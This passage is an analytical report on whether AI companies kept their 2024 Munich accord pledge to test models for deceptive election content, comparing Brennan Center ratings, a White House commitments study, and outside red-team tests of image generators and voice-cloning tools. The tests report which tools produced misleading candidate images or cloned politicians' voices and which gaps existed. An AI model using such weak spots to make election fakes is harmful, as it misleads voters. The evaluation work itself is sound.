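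According to the appendix, the Brennan Center also assumed good faith, following links that companies provided but using no outside information to check their claims. "Met" therefore means that a company gave a satisfactory account of its own work.

| Composite rating on the second commitment | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Met (6) | Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Inflection, OpenAI |
| Partly met (4) | Meta, Snap, Stability AI, TikTok |
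| Not met or not reported (11) | Adobe, GitHub, IBM, Intuit, LG AI Research, LinkedIn, Microsoft, NetApp, Nota, X, Zefr |
| Not applicable (6) | Arm, Gen, McAfee, Trend Micro, TrueMedia, Truepic |

Leaving out the companies marked "not applicable", 11 of 21 got the lowest rating on assessing their models, a larger share than for any other commitment. Public education came next, with 13 of 27. Only 5 of 24 got the lowest rating on the first commitment, which covers watermarks and other ways of tracing content.

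Across all the commitments and all three occasions, 65.5 per cent of the lowest ratings went to companies that had sent no report. But nine of the 11 companies with the lowest composite rating on assessment had reported on other commitments and omitted this one. Three of those nine had reported only in reply to Warner, who hadn't asked about assessment.

### Where the ratings are too generous or too harsh

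Of the six companies rated "met", only Anthropic and Google described tests aimed at elections. Amazon, Inflection and OpenAI got the rating for general red-teaming, which they described only in their emails. ElevenLabs got it for monitoring what its users made and for using an outside team, mentioned in its email, that advised on potential misuse.

The researchers were stricter with Meta than with Amazon, Inflection and OpenAI. None of the four gave examples of red-teaming for deceptive election content, but the researchers rated only Meta "partly met" for this reason. Inflection's ratings were also inconsistent. The Brennan Center marked it down on detecting fakes, responding to them and working with other companies because it reported nothing specific to deceptive election content, but did not apply that objection to its red-teaming. If the researchers had held every company to the standard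 they applied to Meta, only Anthropic and Google would have been rated "met", and perhaps ElevenLabs if monitoring counts as assessment.

TikTok's "partly met" is also generous, since it rests on work on detecting uploaded AI content.

Some of the lowest ratings are too harsh, because they went to companies with no obvious model to assess. NetApp sells data storage and Zefr helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. It is hard to see why the commitment applied to them but not to Gen, a security software company that had also ignored Warner and the accord's website. Adobe and Microsoft, by contrast, both offered public image generators. Their ratings are accurate in that neither company reported an assessment, but other evidence suggests they were doing some testing.

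### A comparison with the White House commitments

That evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scores 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government, starting in 2023. Ten of them also signed the Munich accord. The researchers turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They relied on blog posts, model cards, technical reports and other material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and did not ask the companies to report. Two people answered each question separately for each company. They agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

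Three of the questions concern red-teaming: whether the company did it internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the risks the White House had listed. The table shows these scores beside the Brennan Center's ratings.

| Company | Munich pledge to assess models | White House red-teaming score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Met | 100% |
| OpenAI | Met | 100% |
| Google | Met | 67% |
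| Meta | Partly met | 67% |
| Amazon | Met | 33% |
| Stability AI | Partly met | 33% |
| Microsoft | Not met | 33% |
| Inflection | Met | 0% |
| Adobe | Not met | 0% |
| IBM | Not met | 0% |

The two assessments agree fairly well on the highest- and lowest-rated companies, with Inflection the main exception. Inflection told the Brennan Center by email that it red-teamed its models, and the center accepted this. The White House researchers found a public statement that Inflection's safety team "pressure tests" its models, but no evidence that the tests covered misuse, so they gave it no credit. The Brennan Center published the email after the researchers' cut-off date, so they could not have used it.

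Their notes on Adobe and Microsoft show that little can be inferred from a company's failure to disclose election tests. Adobe had published an account of internal red-teaming of Firefly, its image generator, but scored zero because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Microsoft scored a point for its AI Red Team, which looks for safety and security weaknesses in its latest generative models, but the score concerns its flagship model, Phi-4, rather than Image Creator. Neither finding shows that the company tested for election fakes, though both companies had people red-teaming their models.

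Amazon's technical report on its Nova models, which the search also turned up, describes testing for political misinformation. This testing is closer to the Munich pledge than anything in Amazon's email to the Brennan Center, which did not mention it. Amazon did not publish the results of its red-teaming, however.

A high score on the White House commitments is still weak evidence of how well a company assessed election risks. The commitments' list of risks includes weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. Google lost a point because its tests did not cover how models interact with other systems and tools, which has little to do with whether a model can fake a candidate's voice.

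Both methods also give a low mark when evidence is missing. The White House researchers acknowledged that a company might have kept its promises without publishing proof, and suggested that future commitments require a public report, for example after six months. The Brennan Center went further and proposed independent audits, supervised by outside experts and paid for from a shared fund that signatories would contribute to.

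### Press and political reaction

Critics had expected the lack of evidence to be a problem. In a 2024 commentary for the Brennan Center, Lawrence Norden and the scholar David Evan Harris asked how anyone would judge whether the accord was "anything more than PR window-dressing", but they thought it could make a real difference if companies followed through.

By May, Warner was telling reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef". CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024) reported similar impatience among researchers. Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted to know exactly what the companies were doing and how well it worked.

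Outsiders could not easily check the models themselves. When a company neither published its results nor let outsiders test freely, the public had to rely on its word. At the time, OpenAI's usage policy banned researchers from deliberately getting around its safeguards unless OpenAI supported the work. Researchers could apply to join its network of outside testers, but OpenAI set the rules. More than 350 people from the technology industry, universities and the media had signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testing, much as many companies already protect people who look for security flaws in software.

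The companies that replied to CyberScoop were more optimistic. David Vorhaus, who ran Google's work on election integrity, said that the company did not necessarily have everything right and welcomed outside scrutiny. Dave Leichtman of Microsoft was confident that the signatories would keep their commitments, and he hoped the Brennan Center and other critics would agree after the election that the companies had done a good job.

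The Brennan Center rated Microsoft "met" on six of the accord's eight commitments and "partly met" on transparency. Microsoft got the lowest rating only on the commitment to assess its models.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. This is weak evidence that the companies tested their models as they had pledged, because the finding could have been the same if none had. Forgers may have preferred other tools, or voters may not have believed the fakes.

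Sen. Mark Warner gave his verdict in August 2024, before the US vote, in his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024). He mentioned red-teaming only in passing and mainly criticised other matters, including poor reporting options for victims of impersonation and the lack of a robust, standardised system for sharing information about fakes.

### Tests by outsiders

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that studies online disinformation, ran its own tests instead of relying on company reports. For a study published in March 2024, it wrote 40 requests for misleading pictures about the US election and tried them on four image generators. Half asked for Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and half for scenes suggesting fraud or intimidation at the polls. Researchers first made each request plainly, then tried to get past the safeguards.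 They counted a failure if either attempt produced a picture that at least two of three reviewers found realistic and potentially misleading.

Across all four generators, 41 per cent of the requests succeeded. Midjourney, whose maker had not signed the accord, did worst, with 65 per cent of requests succeeding. The three tools from signatories did better, but their success rates differed greatly between the two kinds of picture. The counts below are calculated from the center's published percentages.

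| Tool (company) | Candidate pictures | Voting pictures | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 28% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 38% |

OpenAI's result matches its 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, which reported hardly any pictures of public figures once the safeguards were in place. The outside testers got no usable picture of a candidate in twenty requests, though that is a small sample. The failures were all in voting scenes, for which OpenAI had published no failure rate.

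The gap between overall rates of 28 and 38 per cent could easily be chance, since each tool received only 40 requests. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but its rate was fairly low because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. A model that made fewer errors would have had a higher rate with the same safeguards. The center also used a broader idea of disinformation than the accord did. A picture of ballots in a dumpster shows no candidate or official and doesn't mislead anyone about how to vote, so it arguably falls outside the accord's definition. The study came out within weeks of the signing, too early to show whether the accord had led anyone to assess their models, so it is best read as a baseline.

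The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested voice-cloning tools from six companies for *Attack of the Voice Clones* (May 2024). ElevenLabs was the only signatory among them. Researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements, such as an admission of election fraud or a warning not to vote, in the voice of each of eight politicians. The tools produced a convincing recording in 193 of 240 tests, or 80 per cent. ElevenLabs did best; its tool produced convincing recordings in 14 of 40 tests. The tools from Speechify and PlayHT produced them in every test.

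As with the image generators, the average for ElevenLabs is misleading. It blocked all 25 attempts to clone Biden, Harris, Trump and the British politicians Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. But shortly before the European Parliament elections in June, it blocked none of the attempts to clone Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, and 14 of the 15 recordings were convincing. An internal test that included a few European leaders would have quickly revealed the gap. In a statement for NPR's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024), ElevenLabs said it blocked the voices of public figures "at high risk of misuse" and acknowledged it had more work to do.

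The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested image generators again for *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), asking Midjourney and ChatGPT for misleading pictures of politicians. Midjourney had promised to block pictures of Biden and Trump before the election, but still made misleading ones in half of the tests. This result is a good reason not to assume that an announced safeguard works.

Tests of chatbots are less relevant, because the accord did not cover text. CyberScoop cited a study from January 2024, a month before the signing, in which the AI Democracy Projects found that five models regularly gave inaccurate answers to questions about voting. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which made four of the five models, later signed the accord.

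None of these tests can show whether a company had run its own. The result for ElevenLabs would have been the same whether it had never tried to clone Macron's voice or had tried, found the weakness and not yet fixed it. Good results are also ambiguous. Image Creator's clean record on candidates suggests that someone had worked on the problem, even though Microsoft reported no assessment. But Image Creator ran on DALL·E 3, so that work may have been OpenAI's.

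Outside tests are more useful for checking specific claims. Once OpenAI published a rate for pictures of public figures, others could check it against their own results.

### Demands before the 2026 midterms

Nine of the companies that received Sen. Mark Warner's March 2026 letter had signed the accord, counting TikTok's US business. According to *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), from Warner's office, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate the week before.

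Warner listed six measures for companies that make AI or editing tools and ten for social media platforms, but neither list included model testing. The closest he came was asking toolmakers to look for impersonation campaigns that use their products and to contact the victims, which is monitoring rather than assessment.

In an open letter in June, Verified Voting and other civil society groups asked companies to recommit to the accord, which would revive the pledge to assess models. They also asked companies to "provide public information on implementation". Their letter went beyond the accord by asking that chatbots send people to election offices or trusted nonpartisan sources instead of answering questions about when, where and how to vote.

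The groups wanted transparency reports before and after the November elections, with figures on the election-related problems companies found, what the companies did about them, and what users asked. They did not ask for the results of model tests, so a company could have supplied every figure without disclosing how often its image generator would produce a fake image of a candidate.
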